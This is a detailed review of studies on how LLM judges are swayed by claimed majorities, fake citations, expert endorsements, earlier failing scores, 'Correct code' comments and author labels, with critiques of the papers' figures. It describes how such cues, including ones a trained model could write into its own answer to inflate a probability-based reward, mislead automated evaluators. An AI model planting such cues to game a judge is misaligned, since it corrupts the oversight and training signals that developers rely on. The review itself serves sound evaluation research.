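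The order of the answers probably works against the explanation. CALM's released data always puts the better answer first, and GPT-4o favours the first answer. If Ye and colleagues kept that order, this preference would have made GPT-4o more likely to choose the better answer despite a claim that most people prefer the other one.

The majority backs the worse answer in CALM's examples, but the paper gives no general rule for which answer the majority backs. If it sometimes backed the better answer, some of the 13 changes could have corrected wrong verdicts. If it always did, it could only have changed the verdicts GPT-4o got wrong, about 35 in 100. It would have had to overturn more than a third of those, which is a lot for a judge that a majority on the other side doesn't move at all.

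None of the four differences is a convincing explanation, though an unusual set of 150 pairs seems the most likely. The cheapest way to find out is to rerun the test, changing one thing at a time. GPT-4o was still available in October 2026 at about $7.30 per 1,000 judgments, so three verdicts on each of 150 pairs would cost a little over $3.

### Typed decision models

A claim that most people prefer one answer sways several typed decision models far more than it sways any language model of 2026. Five of the eight typed decision models count as biased: Jev, Kev 4B, Perplexity Decider, Clef and Clef Flash.

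The table shows the excess in the main experiment, where the request keeps CALM's prompt as one block of text. The last two columns compare the robustness rates in that format and in a second format that puts the question, each answer and the added sentence in separate labelled fields.

| Model | Excess (in 100) | Robustness rate: one block | Separate fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clef | 27 | 73% | 93% |
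| Perplexity Decider | 26 | 74% | 80% |
| Jev | 20 | 78% | 76% |
| Kev 4B | 19 | 81% | 80% |
| Clef Flash | 12 | 88% | 85% |
| D1 | 7 | 93% | 92% |
| Tev1 4B | 4 | 96% | 91% |
| Solar Decide | 3 | 87% | 85% |

Qwen3.8-27B, the parent of Clef and Perplexity Decider, has an excess of only 6. The extra verdicts for the backed answer are again the fairer comparison, at 9 in 100 for Qwen3.8-27B, 26 for Perplexity Decider and 27 for Clef. Without the cue, both typed decision models pick the better answer in 75% of pairs, slightly more often than their parent. With it, they do so in about 49% and 48%, so a developer who replaced Qwen3.8-27B with either of them would have a judge no better than a coin toss when the cue backs the wrong answer.

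The cue has more effect on the typed decision model than on the language model. Lukassen and colleagues list the retraining, the form of the request, the missing explanation and the way the verdict is read out as possible causes, and say that their design can't separate them. The missing explanation is a plausible cause, because Qwen3.8-27B compares the answers in writing before it decides and the typed decision models don't. But GPT-3.5 Turbo also writes an explanation, and it still follows the majority.

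Putting the majority sentence in its own field, with the wording unchanged, raises Clef's robustness rate by 20 points. Perplexity Decider, which has the same parent, gains only 6 points, and most of the other models get slightly worse. Separate fields are therefore not a general defence. By the paper's rule, seven of the eight models are biased in this format, against five in the first.

### When the probability moves but the verdict stands

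Like a citation, a majority claim can move a typed decision model's probability without changing its verdict. The robustness rate misses such hidden shifts.

For the median model, a claimed majority raises the probability of the backed answer by 0.10 on average. The rise is 0.06 when the claimed majority is 60% and 0.13 when it is 90%. Resending the same prompt moves the probability by only 0.003. The majority cue is one of four cues under which the median model keeps its verdict but moves its probability by more than 0.10 on 19 to 24% of prompts. The verdict changes about as often, so counting only changed verdicts misses about half of the prompts on which the cue has a clear effect.

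Whether this matters depends on how the developer uses the output. If only the winner counts, as in a ranking of models, a shift that doesn't change the winner is harmless. In training, the probability itself can be the reward. Suppose Clef compares each answer from the model being trained with a fixed reference answer, and gives one of the model's answers a 0.20 probability of being better. If Clef moved by its average of 0.26, a claimed majority for that answer would raise the probability to 0.46. A reward based on the verdict would stay at 0, since the reference still wins, but a reward based on the probability would more than double, and training would make the model more likely to write whatever came with the higher reward.

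The repeat put the majority claim outside the answers, where the model being trained can't write. The model could write "most readers agree with this explanation" inside its answer, but Lukassen and colleagues didn't test that. The risk is more direct when the judge's input already includes votes or ratings, as it might for answers copied from a forum.

A well-calibrated model can still be swayed by a claim that most people prefer one answer. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right in 80% of the cases where it gives a probability of 0.8. Perplexity Decider is among the best calibrated of the eight on the preference set, but only Clef follows the claimed majority more.

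### An earlier score as a cue

A majority claim gives the judge other people's supposed opinion of an answer. Many automated systems accidentally give the judge an earlier opinion too. For example, a model writes a draft, a judge scores it, the model revises it, and the next judge sees the new draft along with the old score.

Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested whether a previous score affects a judge's new one. They had GPT-5.2 write 20 decent but not excellent texts: summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers. Eight judges scored each text from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark.

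The same text appeared in three versions of the prompt. The first had only the task, the text and the scoring criteria. The second added that the text was a revision. The third also gave an attempt number and an earlier score, which the researchers drew at random between 0 and 3.99. They kept the score below the pass mark because texts that pass are not normally judged again. The score was unrelated to the text's quality, but the prompt didn't include this information. The table compares the third version with the first.

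| Judge | Change in average score (0 to 5) | Change in pass rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

For seven of the eight judges, the 95% interval for the change in score lies below zero, though only barely for Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.3 70B. The exception is Llama 3.1 8B, whose rise in pass rate is also within the range of chance. Larger or stronger judges are not consistently less affected. Llama 3.2 3B is more affected than the larger Llama models, but the two largest effects are in commercial models.

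The effect also depends on the kind of text. Averaged over the judges, the score fell by about 0.3 for summaries, creative writing and factual answers, but by only 0.05 for code reviews. This pattern is rough because there were only five texts of each kind.

The third version also included the attempt number and mentioned a revision, so Kapetanovic and colleagues treat the result as the effect of the whole block of information, not of the earlier score alone. For some judges, they also examined the probabilities assigned to each possible score. Adding the block changed these probabilities a lot, most clearly for GPT-4.1, but changing the earlier score from one failing value to another had little effect. This is consistent with judges treating any earlier score below 4 as a sign that the text has already failed. The pattern resembles CALM's claim that a majority sways judges whatever its size.

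A separate experiment used classification data from industry, where people had labelled the correct category. When judges saw the block of earlier information, they missed 48% of the wrong labels they would otherwise have corrected, and they changed 10% of their correct judgments to the wrong label the block suggested.

The main experiment used only low earlier scores, so it can't show whether a high score would raise the next one. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested both directions, using earlier verdicts instead of scores. Their four judges, which included Claude Opus 4.7, had to decide whether an AI agent had completed a task, and could run code or query databases to check. The researchers took each judge's majority verdict from three runs, then added a note that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite conclusion.

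The note overturned up to 40% of correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the dataset. A much weaker remark, from someone who admitted to only skimming the work, still overturned about 10%. These rates include verdicts that flipped by chance, though taking the majority of three runs should keep that share small. On four of the five datasets, a false claim of failure overturned more correct verdicts than a false claim of success. An earlier failing score may therefore mislead a judge more than an earlier passing one, at least when the score is attributed to an expert.

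## Authority and majority claims behind wrong answers

A changed verdict on a preference pair isn't necessarily a mistake, because the two answers may be equally good. Questions with an answer key remove that doubt. If a judge picks the correct option on a chemistry exam question and then switches because a professor supposedly favours another, the cue has caused an error.

Most of these experiments ask the model to choose among the options of an exam question, which differs somewhat from grading two answers written by other models. The judge's own knowledge matters more on exam questions, because a judge that is confident in its answer is unlikely to be swayed by what others claim.

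### Five judges and two kinds of question

*Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested both cues on both kinds of question. The judges were three ordinary language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3) and two reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1 and R1-70b). Each reasoning model can be compared with a related ordinary model, because DeepSeek-R1 belongs to the same family as DeepSeek-V3, and R1-70b is a version of Llama 3.3 that DeepSeek trained on R1's output.

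The judges evaluated four preference sets of answer pairs and four fact sets from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions with ten options each. Every set had 100 items. Wang and colleagues always had the claimed majority, or the invented source or expert, support an answer that was wrong or that the dataset ranked lower. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, averaged over the five judges.

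| Set | Content | Majority claim | Authority cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerton (preference) | mixed tasks | −38 | +8 |
| Orca (preference) | answers to academic questions | −26 | +2 |
| Python (preference) | programs | −19 | −1 |
| Truthy (preference) | answers that differ in factual accuracy | −17 | −1 |
| Mathematics (fact) | calculation | −4 | −14 |
| Chemistry (fact) | principles and applications | 0 | −16 |
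| History (fact) | interpretation of events | −2 | −17 |
| Psychology (fact) | concepts and cases | −2 | −11 |

Majority claims lower accuracy mainly on preference sets, while authority cues do so mainly on fact sets. Some judges moved much further than the averages. On the Emerton pairs, a claimed majority cut Llama 3.3's accuracy from 75% to 19%, so the judge was mostly repeating the claim. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 70% to 25% on the same pairs, while GPT-4o fell only from 76% to 65%. With an authority cue, DeepSeek-V3 dropped from 51% to 20% in chemistry. DeepSeek-R1 hardly moved in mathematics (94% to 91%), where it answered almost every question correctly.

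On a pair of answers, accuracy and the robustness rate (RR) together reveal which way the verdicts moved:

Right verdicts lost − wrong verdicts corrected = fall in accuracy

Right verdicts lost + wrong verdicts corrected = 1 − RR

Llama 3.3's robustness rate on the Emerton pairs was 34%, meaning it changed 66 verdicts in 100, and its accuracy fell by 56 points. It therefore switched 61 of its 75 right verdicts to wrong and corrected 5 of its 25 wrong ones. Those 5 corrections went against the claimed majority, so they give a rough idea of how many changes were due to chance. DeepSeek-R1 switched 37 verdicts on these pairs from right to wrong and corrected 1.

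The same calculation shows that the published figures for Llama 3.3 are inconsistent. Its accuracy fell by 30 points on the Python pairs and 28 on the Truthy pairs, but its robustness rates imply that only 23% and 19% of its verdicts changed. Accuracy can't fall by more than the share of verdicts that changed, so some of these numbers must be wrong or come from different runs.

GPT-4o's loss of 4 to 11 points on the preference sets also differs from the October 2026 repeat of CALM, where a claimed majority did not lower the model's score. Wang and colleagues told the judge to reply with a single letter, while the judge in CALM is told to give a short explanation first. Running both formats on the same pairs would show whether the explanation reduces the effect of a claimed majority.

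### Why the two cues trade places

Wang and colleagues suggest that models believe experts more readily on difficult technical questions and rely on their own reasoning on questions of preference. This could be sensible, since a real professor's belief is evidence about chemistry and a real majority's taste is evidence about preferences.

A simpler possible explanation is the wording of the cues. In the preference pair that Wang and colleagues print as an example, the authority cue is a bracket after the answer that cites an invented book from Oxford University Press but doesn't claim that the answer is right. In their example from the history set, a renowned Harvard professor names the wrong option as the answer. If the other items followed these examples, the test compared a citation on preference sets with a direct endorsement on fact sets, and the endorsement may be the stronger cue.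 Adding the professor's endorsement to the preference pairs would show whether it is.

The 8-point gain on the Emerton pairs surprised Wang and colleagues, who propose that an expert citation prompts the judge to check the answer more carefully. A simpler explanation is that some judges mark down an answer with a fake citation, as most judges did in the 2026 repeat. GPT-4o's results fit this explanation well. Its accuracy rose from 66% to 80% and its robustness rate was 86%, so the 14% of verdicts that changed all moved away from the answer with the authority cue.

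The average gain is less reliable because the starting points vary a lot between tests. Without any cue, the five judges averaged 66% on the Emerton pairs in the authority test and 73% in the majority test. The authority cue raised the average to 74%, only one point above the starting point in the majority test. Without a cue, DeepSeek-V3 scored 54% in one test and 70% in the other, though the task should have been the same. Wang and colleagues don't explain these gaps. Separate draws of 100 pairs could easily differ by ten points, so changes of a few points in their tables are weak evidence of an effect.

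### Changed answers with unchanged accuracy

In some of the fact sets, judges changed many answers while their accuracy stayed the same. Under a claimed majority, R1-70b kept only 48% of its mathematics answers but scored 37% both before and after. Random variation could produce this result, since the judges ran at a temperature of 0.7. Wang and colleagues averaged three runs, which makes the accuracies steadier, but they don't report how often the runs agreed, so we can't subtract the changes due to noise.

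Their test of distraction can stand in for one. In it, they added an irrelevant sentence, such as a remark that answer A will go hiking at the weekend, once to the right option and once to a wrong one. These are the shares of chemistry answers that stayed the same:

| Judge | Irrelevant sentence | Majority claim | Authority cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37–42% | 37% | 40% |
| Llama 3.3 | 82–88% | 55% | 27% |
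| DeepSeek-V3 | 75–76% | 74% | 30% |
| R1-70b | 66–68% | 47% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92% | 82% | 79% |

GPT-4o changed about six in ten of its chemistry answers whichever sentence Wang and colleagues added, so its low robustness rates there probably aren't evidence that majority or expert claims swayed it. DeepSeek-V3 changed its answers no more often for a claimed majority than for a distracting sentence about a hiking trip, but the authority cue made it change 70% of them. Llama 3.3 changed its answers far more often for either cue than for the distraction. These comparisons are rough because the runs differ in more than the added sentence. GPT-4o's accuracy without a cue was 30% in the distraction test and 53% in the other two.

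Accuracy can also stay the same when a majority cue changes a judge's answers. With ten options, the judge can move from one wrong option to another that the majority supposedly favours. Detecting this requires comparing how often the judge picks the backed option with and without the cue. If changes were random, roughly one in nine would land on that option. Wang and colleagues don't report this count, so their near-zero losses on fact sets show that majority cues rarely moved judges off a right answer, but leave open whether judges followed the cues when they would otherwise have answered wrongly.

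### Are reasoning models easier to sway?

Wang and colleagues write that reasoning models tend to be more vulnerable to majority claims, but their own figures suggest the opposite. This table averages each judge's change in accuracy, in percentage points, over the four sets of each kind.

| Judge | Majority, preference sets | Majority, fact sets | Authority, preference sets | Authority, fact sets |
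|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −7 | −1 | +5 | −7 |
| Llama 3.3 | −37 | +1 | −1 | −14 |
| R1-70b (reasoning) | −28 | −3 | +3 | −20 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −33 | −3 | 0 | −22 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | −21 | −2 | +3 | −11 |

DeepSeek-R1 lost less accuracy to majorities than DeepSeek-V3 on every preference set: 36 points against 45, 17 against 36, 16 against 30, and 13 against 19. R1-70b lost less than Llama 3.3 on three of the four. GPT-4o held up best although it isn't a reasoning model, but it is the only one of the three ordinary models whose results suggest that reasoning doesn't help. Reasoning seems to reduce the effect of a majority without removing it, since even DeepSeek-R1 lost about 20 points on average.

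Results for authority cues on fact sets were mixed. DeepSeek-R1 lost half as much accuracy as DeepSeek-V3, but R1-70b lost more than Llama 3.3. DeepSeek-R1 was also more accurate to begin with. In the authority test, it scored above 90% in mathematics and chemistry, where DeepSeek-V3 scored 60% and 51%. Its resistance may come from better subject knowledge rather than from evaluating the professor's claim more carefully.

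Some of the majority figures for the reasoning models are also doubtful. For each model, Wang and colleagues report the same accuracies and robustness rate for history as for psychology. In the authority test, DeepSeek-R1 scored 69% on history and 82% on psychology without a cue, so the 82% listed for both subjects in the majority test was probably copied into the history column by mistake. A later section covers three remedies that Wang and colleagues tried on the Truthy and chemistry sets.

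### How much the expert's rank matters

A professor's endorsement is stronger evidence than a schoolchild's, so a judge that tells them apart is at least responding to the content of the cue. *Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) tested whether judges do this, using four ranks of endorser in each field. The ranks ran from high schooler to professor in science, from first-year student to board-certified physician in medicine, and from undergraduate to senior legal counsel in law.

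Eleven open models with up to 32 billion parameters answered exam questions. Each question appeared in nine versions: one without a cue, four in which a person of one of four ranks endorsed the right answer, and four in which that person endorsed a wrong one. The cue was a single line saying that a person of that rank "thinks the answer is B", with no reasons. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for two of the models on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Without a cue, the 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 54% and Gemma 2 9B scored 62%.

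| Endorser | DeepSeek-R1 8B: backs right answer | backs wrong answer | Gemma 2 9B: backs right answer | backs wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | −13 | −2 | −8 | +2 |
| Third-year medical student | −5 | −3 | +1 | −1 |
| Chief medical resident | +12 | −9 | +7 | −4 |
| Board-certified physician | +38 | −36 | +27 | −23 |

Wrong endorsements reduce accuracy more as the endorser's rank rises, with most of the increase at the last step up in rank. DeepSeek-R1 8B lost about four times as much accuracy when the physician endorsed a wrong answer as when the chief resident did. In other fields, a lower-ranked endorser sometimes has a larger effect. On law exams, Gemma 3 12B lost 25 points when a third-year law student backed a wrong answer and 22 when a law clerk did.

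In the first row, where a first-year student backed the right answer, both models did worse than with no endorsement. Mammen and colleagues say DeepSeek-R1 8B's gains start near zero at this rank, but their table shows a 13-point loss. The models apparently took the student's support as a reason to avoid an answer.

Deferring to the physician isn't obviously a mistake. DeepSeek-R1 8B's accuracy rose 38 points when the physician was right and fell 36 when the physician was wrong, so an endorser who was right in more than about 48% of cases would have raised its accuracy overall. Real physicians are presumably right more often than that on medical exam questions. The danger is that anyone can type the words "board-certified physician". A wrong endorsement attributed to a physician also made DeepSeek-R1 8B more confident. The entropy of its answer probabilities, which is lower when a model concentrates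 on one option, fell by 0.26.

The results are limited because Mammen and colleagues read each answer directly from the probabilities of the answer letters and never let the models write anything. Four of the eleven models are reasoning models, but they couldn't reason without writing, so the conclusion that such models defer to experts despite their chain of thought goes beyond the evidence.

Many of the models also did badly without any cue. On the algebra questions they scored between 18% and 36%, and the printed example has five options, so some were close to guessing. A few improved when someone backed a wrong answer. Qwen3-4B-Thinking scored 26% on MedQA without a cue and 22 points more when a first-year student backed a wrong option, perhaps because the extra line made it clear that the answer should be a letter. Comparing such models with their baseline means little, but comparing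 their scores across ranks is still informative. When a physician replaced the first-year student, Qwen3-4B-Thinking scored 17 points below its baseline, though only the job title in the prompt had changed.

### AuthorityBench: true and false claims, real and fake citations

The experiments so far attached the cue to a wrong answer, or to right and wrong answers in turn, but none compared a real source with an invented one. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, RN and Kumar, 2026), a paper from the machine learning conference ICML, makes that comparison for both true and false claims. Its benchmark, AuthorityBench, has 220,564 prompts, about 55,000 for each combination of true or false claim and real or invented citation. The claims come from Wikipedia-based statements and from questions on science, law and medicine, and every claim also appears without a citation.

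Seven models responded to the claims, and another language model, Qwen3-8B, marked each response as a hallucination or not, with the truth of the claim in front of it. Khurana and colleagues concentrate on true claims with an invented citation:

| Model | Error rate on these claims | Rise over true claims without a citation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | +22 |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 37% | +20 |
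| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47% | +15 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 23% | +10 |
| Phi-4 Mini | 41% | +4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 24% | +4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 16% | +3 |

The paper calls this the worst condition for every model, but its tables show two exceptions. Without any citation, Gemma 3 4B made errors on 42% of false claims and DeepSeek V3.2 on 19%, both higher than their rates in the table above.

A model that denies a true claim because it comes with a citation isn't deferring to the citation, though Khurana and colleagues present the effect as deference to authority. Llama 3.1 8B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT 5.4 mini also made fewer errors on false claims when an invented citation accompanied them, by 7 points for Claude and 14 for Llama. These three models became more likely to reject a cited claim whether or not it was true, like the judges that favor an answer less when it has a fake citation. Only the two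 Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini made more errors on false claims, by up to 5 points, as one would expect if they trusted the source.

Real citations didn't help either. They raised the error rate on true claims in six of the seven models, by up to 16 points for GPT 5.4 mini. But by design, half of the citations came from a different field than the claim they accompanied. Khurana and colleagues had no real references for the general knowledge claims, so they borrowed authors, journals and years from science, law and medicine. Error rates on true general knowledge claims with an invented citation reached 77% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 78% for Llama 3.1 8B. A model that doubts a claim from Wikipedia because of an unrelated paper is making a mistake, but the result doesn't show how it would treat a source that supports the claim.

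The grading adds some doubt because the grader, Qwen3-8B, received the cue under study, the citation details, along with each response. If a model replied that it couldn't find the source, the grader might have counted this as a denial of the claim. Two researchers labelled 1,500 responses as a check, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.83 (1 would be perfect agreement), but Khurana and colleagues give no separate figures for responses with and without citations.

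The prestige of the journal made almost no difference to the models' error rates. Each invented citation named one of 480 venues, sorted into four tiers by published rankings. Each model's error rate varied by only 0.5 to 3.7 points between tiers, and it didn't rise or fall steadily with prestige in any model. The format of the citation mattered more, changing error rates by 4 to 17 points. Opening the prompt with "According to" and the source was among the two worst formats for five of the seven models, and giving only a name and a year was the safest for six.

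This contrasts with the steep effect of rank in *Who Endorsed It?*. The two experiments differ in models, questions and measures, so the contrast may not be real. If it is, one reason could be that rank is explicit in a job title, while a model has to know how good a journal is. Another could be that several of these models treated the citation as suspicious, and a better journal name doesn't make an invented article less suspicious.

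How well a model knows a fact probably matters more than who vouches for a wrong answer. *GASLIGHTBENCH* used false citations, flattery and similar pressure to back statements that anyone can check, and leading models still answered 92 to 98% of single prompts correctly. Results varied widely when the pressure continued over four turns.

### An expert's name on wrong code

Programs are a clean test of a judge because their output is either right or wrong. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Judge Code by Its Cover*, used 200 problems from a programming contest in each of five languages (C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go), with one correct and one incorrect human solution per problem. The judge read the task and the code, reasoned in writing and declared the code correct or incorrect.

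One paper opens with a Python program that should count the primes up to 300. The program tests whether each number is divisible by 1, which every number is, so it rejects them all and prints 0. The judge called the program incorrect. After the researchers added a comment saying that a code expert had written the program, the judge called it correct.

The example suggests a larger effect than they measured. They drew the expert comment at random from ten versions, all of which also promised that the code was right, for instance by saying that it "guarantees a correct solution". The table averages results over the five languages. The first column gives the share of incorrect programs that the judge caught without any comment, and the next two show how that share changed. The last column shows how the share of correct programs that the judge accepted changed when a comment said that a beginner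 had written them. All changes are in percentage points.

| Judge | Wrong code caught, no comment | With expert comment | With the comment "correct code" | Right code accepted, with beginner comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60% | −2 | −11 | −5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 90% | −1 | −8 | −14 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 65% | 0 | −10 | −3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 79% | 0 | −17 | −12 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 79% | +1 | −23 | −1 |
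| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 0 | −25 | −4 |

On average, the expert comment had little effect on any of the six judges. GPT-4o was the only one that caught fewer wrong programs with the comment in all five languages, and its largest drop was 4 points, in Java. CodeLlama-34B, an older code-specialised model outside this group, was affected more. It caught only 21% of the wrong Python programs without the comment, and 8% with it.

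The two-word comment "Correct code" at the top of the file had a far greater effect, making Llama 3.1 8B miss another 25 wrong programs in 100. The expert comment also says the code is correct, at greater length and with an author added, yet it had little effect. Moon and colleagues don't explain the difference. The short comment may look like a label from an earlier check, while a guarantee from "a master of programming" sounds like boasting. If so, an apparent verdict on the code, rather than its author's reputation, sways these judges. The endorsements in the exam experiments also state a verdict.

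The beginner comment did more harm than the expert comment for every judge in the table, though the difference was slight for Llama 3.1 70B. GPT-4o mini rejected 14 more correct programs in 100 when told that a beginner had written them. Both comments also made a claim about quality (the beginner comment warned that the code might contain errors), so neither isolates the effect of the author's standing.

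Moon and colleagues also had Gemini 2.0 Flash write test cases for the Python problems and judge each program by working through them. With the test cases, the expert comment made it accept 1 more wrong program in 100 instead of 3 more, and the "correct code" comment made it accept 7 more instead of 12. But the judge became stricter with all code. Without any comment, it accepted 64% of the correct programs, down from 80%, so the test cases caused far more wrong verdicts than the expert comment had.

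## The same text under different claimed authors

The comments in the code experiments combined an author's standing with a claim about the code's quality. Other experiments keep the text the same and change only the name or description of its author, so any shift in the score beyond the judge's usual variation between runs comes from that change.

An experimenter who compares only two labels, such as "written by a person" and "written by a language model", can measure the gap between their scores but can't tell whether the first label raised the score or the second lowered it. To find out, the experimenter also needs a version of the prompt that names no author, which researchers call the blind condition. If a text scores 95 in the blind condition, 94 with the person label and 93 with the language model label, both labels lowered the score, and a preference for human authors explains only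 one of the two points lost under the language model label.

### Famous and obsolete model names

In CALM's name test, the six judges from 2024 each kept between 83.5% and 87.7% of their verdicts. They repeated 89.8% on average when nothing changed, so the name test changed, on average, between 2 and 6 more verdicts per 100 than a plain rerun. Invented citations changed an average of 11 more per 100, and claimed majorities 21 more.

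Names look like the weakest of the three cues, but the comparison is biased toward that result because the judge prompt warns against names and not against the other two. Ye and colleagues also don't specify which names they used or which answer received the more famous one. If the better answer had the famous name, most verdicts would stay the same even if the judge trusted the name completely.

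In their repeat, Lukassen and colleagues put false model names on the answers. For each of the 439 pairs, they drew a strong current name for the worse answer (GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro) and an old, weak one for the better answer (Llama-2-7B, GPT-3.5 or Mistral-7B). These names appeared everywhere in the prompt, including the verdict instruction, which told the judge, for example, to write A if Mistral-7B was better and B if Claude Opus 5.5 was better.

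| Judge | Excess under false names (in 100) |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 |
| GPT-4o | 6 |
| Five language models of 2026 | 1 to 6 |
| Most affected typed decision model | 21 |

Under the paper's rule, three of the eight typed decision models count as biased by names, but none of the five language models from 2026 do. A judge with an excess of 6 can react slightly to names without counting as biased. The three typed decision models favoured the supposedly famous author even though their requests contained the same instruction to ignore names.

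OpenAI trained the two 2024 judges before Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 existed, so the judges can't have learned anything about either model. They could still recognise the family name and detect that 5.6 is higher than 3.5. Their changed verdicts may therefore reflect a guess based on version numbers more than a reputation learned in training.

In about a third of the prompts, three of the newer judges (Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash) saw the worse answer labelled with the name of another model from their own family. A judge that favours its own family would therefore look like one that trusts famous names. Comparing the results for each name would separate the two effects, and Qwen3.8-27B gives a second check because its family isn't among the names.

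The test also lacks a control with two meaningless names. Replacing "Assistant A" throughout a prompt changes its wording as well as the claimed author, so a judge might change a few verdicts whatever the new label was. Repeating the test with invented names such as "Model Oriole" and "Model Heron" would show how many verdicts change for that reason.

### False names of rival models

A judge that favours its own model family or distrusts a competitor should score the same text differently depending on the claimed author. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, tested this with OpenAI's o3-mini, Deepseek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and Mistral. Each model wrote 50 short statements on each of 24 contested topics, such as lockdowns, social media regulation and Taiwan's sovereignty, for 4,800 in total.

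All four models then rated their agreement with every statement, from 0 to 100%, under ten conditions. One condition gave no author. The others attributed the statement to "a person", to a person from France, China or the USA, to an unnamed language model, or to one of the four models by name. The 192,000 ratings include thousands in which a model rated its own statement attributed to another model, or another model's statement attributed to it.

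A judge could disagree with a well-written statement, so agreement isn't the same as quality. The average ratings in the blind condition were also above 90% and mostly near 95%, so a label could raise them by about 5 points at most but could lower them nearly to zero. Any label that makes a model's ratings less stable will therefore tend to look like a penalty.

The models did not generally favor statements attributed to them. Deepseek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral agreed less with statements under their own names than with the same statements in the blind condition. The only model that agreed more was o3-mini, by a small margin.

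The results are more mixed on individual topics. On the origin of the COVID-19 pandemic, Mistral's agreement was 98.3% when the prompt named Mistral as the author and between 94.5% and 94.8% when it named one of the other three. On politics and international relations, Grok 2 rated statements lower when they were attributed to Deepseek, even if another model had written them. Germani and Spitale chose these cases from many combinations of evaluator, topic and author, and some gaps of a few points are bound to appear by chance among so many.

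A model may rate a text lower when the text is attributed to the model itself. Deepseek Reasoner gave 50% to two statements by Grok 2 in favour of Taiwan's independence when it saw no author. When the prompt named Deepseek Reasoner as the author, it gave them 0%, with the explanation that the position contradicted the One-China policy. With its own name attached, the model apparently rated the statements against the position it was expected to hold.

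### "Human-authored" and "AI-generated"

Labels that distinguish human from machine writing are becoming common, partly because the European Union's AI Act requires some of them. In *Label Effects*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested people and language model judges with the labels "Human Authored" and "AI-Generated". They took 150 health questions with answers by human professionals and had GPT-4o write a second set of answers of similar length and format. Each answer could appear under either label, regardless of who wrote it.

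Forty people without medical training each read 12 questions with answers and rated their trust on several items. The researchers averaged these ratings into a score from 1 to 5. No participant saw the same answer under both labels.

| Real author | Label "Human Authored" | Label "AI-Generated" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health professional | 3.67 | 3.56 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o | 3.92 | 3.78 | 0.14 |

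Across both kinds of answer, the human label raised the average rating by 0.13 points (3.80 against 3.67). Sun and colleagues report two effect sizes for this difference, 0.39 in their text and 0.23 beside the averages. The smaller one fits better, because individual ratings varied by about 0.63 points around the average, and 0.13 is about a fifth of that.

Trust depended more on who wrote an answer than on who was said to have written it. Participants gave GPT-4o's answers an average trust rating of 3.85 and the professionals' answers 3.62, a gap of 0.23. The paper calls this the smaller of the two effects, but its own averages show the reverse. Participants trusted GPT-4o's answers more, but they trusted an answer less when it was labeled as a machine's. The label was therefore poor guidance by their own standards, though a layperson's trust doesn't show whether medical advice is correct.

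Eight judges, including GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.2, then rated the answers on the same scale. All eight gave higher ratings under the human label, and most of the gaps were statistically significant. All eight also preferred GPT-4o's answers to the professionals'. The people had shown both preferences too.

Sun and colleagues plot the judges' ratings and discuss only their direction and statistical significance, so their argument doesn't establish whether judges or people react more strongly. When judges run at a temperature of 0, even a tiny gap can be statistically significant.

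Participants never saw an answer without a label, so we can't tell from their ratings whether "Human Authored" raised trust or "AI-Generated" lowered it. Eye-tracking gives a hint, since participants looked at the label more often when it named a human and at the answer more often when it named a machine. Reading more carefully after a warning is sensible, and some of the lost trust may come from what participants noticed when they did. The next section covers Sun and colleagues' search for a similar pattern inside the language models.

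They suggest that judges could acquire this habit from people, because developers train models on human preferences. People and judges leaning the same way is weak evidence for that. A model might equally have learned the habit before preference training, from the many articles that warn about unreliable machine writing. Running the same test on a model before and after preference training would show when the gap appears.

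### Do people react more than judges?

People's distrust of machine labels isn't limited to health questions. The Decoder's *People distrust headlines labeled as AI generated* summarises two University of Zurich experiments with nearly 2,000 people. Participants found headlines labeled as AI-generated less credible and were less willing to share them, whether or not the headlines were true and whether a human or a machine had written them. They assumed that a machine had written the whole article, which the label didn't state.

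Germani and Spitale's models reacted much less to the idea of a machine author. Compared with the blind condition, the attribution to an unnamed language model changed agreement by these amounts, in percentage points:

| Evaluator | Statement attributed to "an LLM" |
|---|---|
| Mistral | −0.85 |
| Deepseek Reasoner | −0.53 |
| Grok 2 | −0.34 |
| o3-mini | +0.60 |

All four differences are statistically significant, but this reflects the number of ratings more than the importance of the differences. The gap between human and machine authors is even smaller. The three models that marked down a machine author also marked down "a person" a little, and o3-mini gave "a person" 0.67 points more than in the blind condition, almost the same increase as for a machine.

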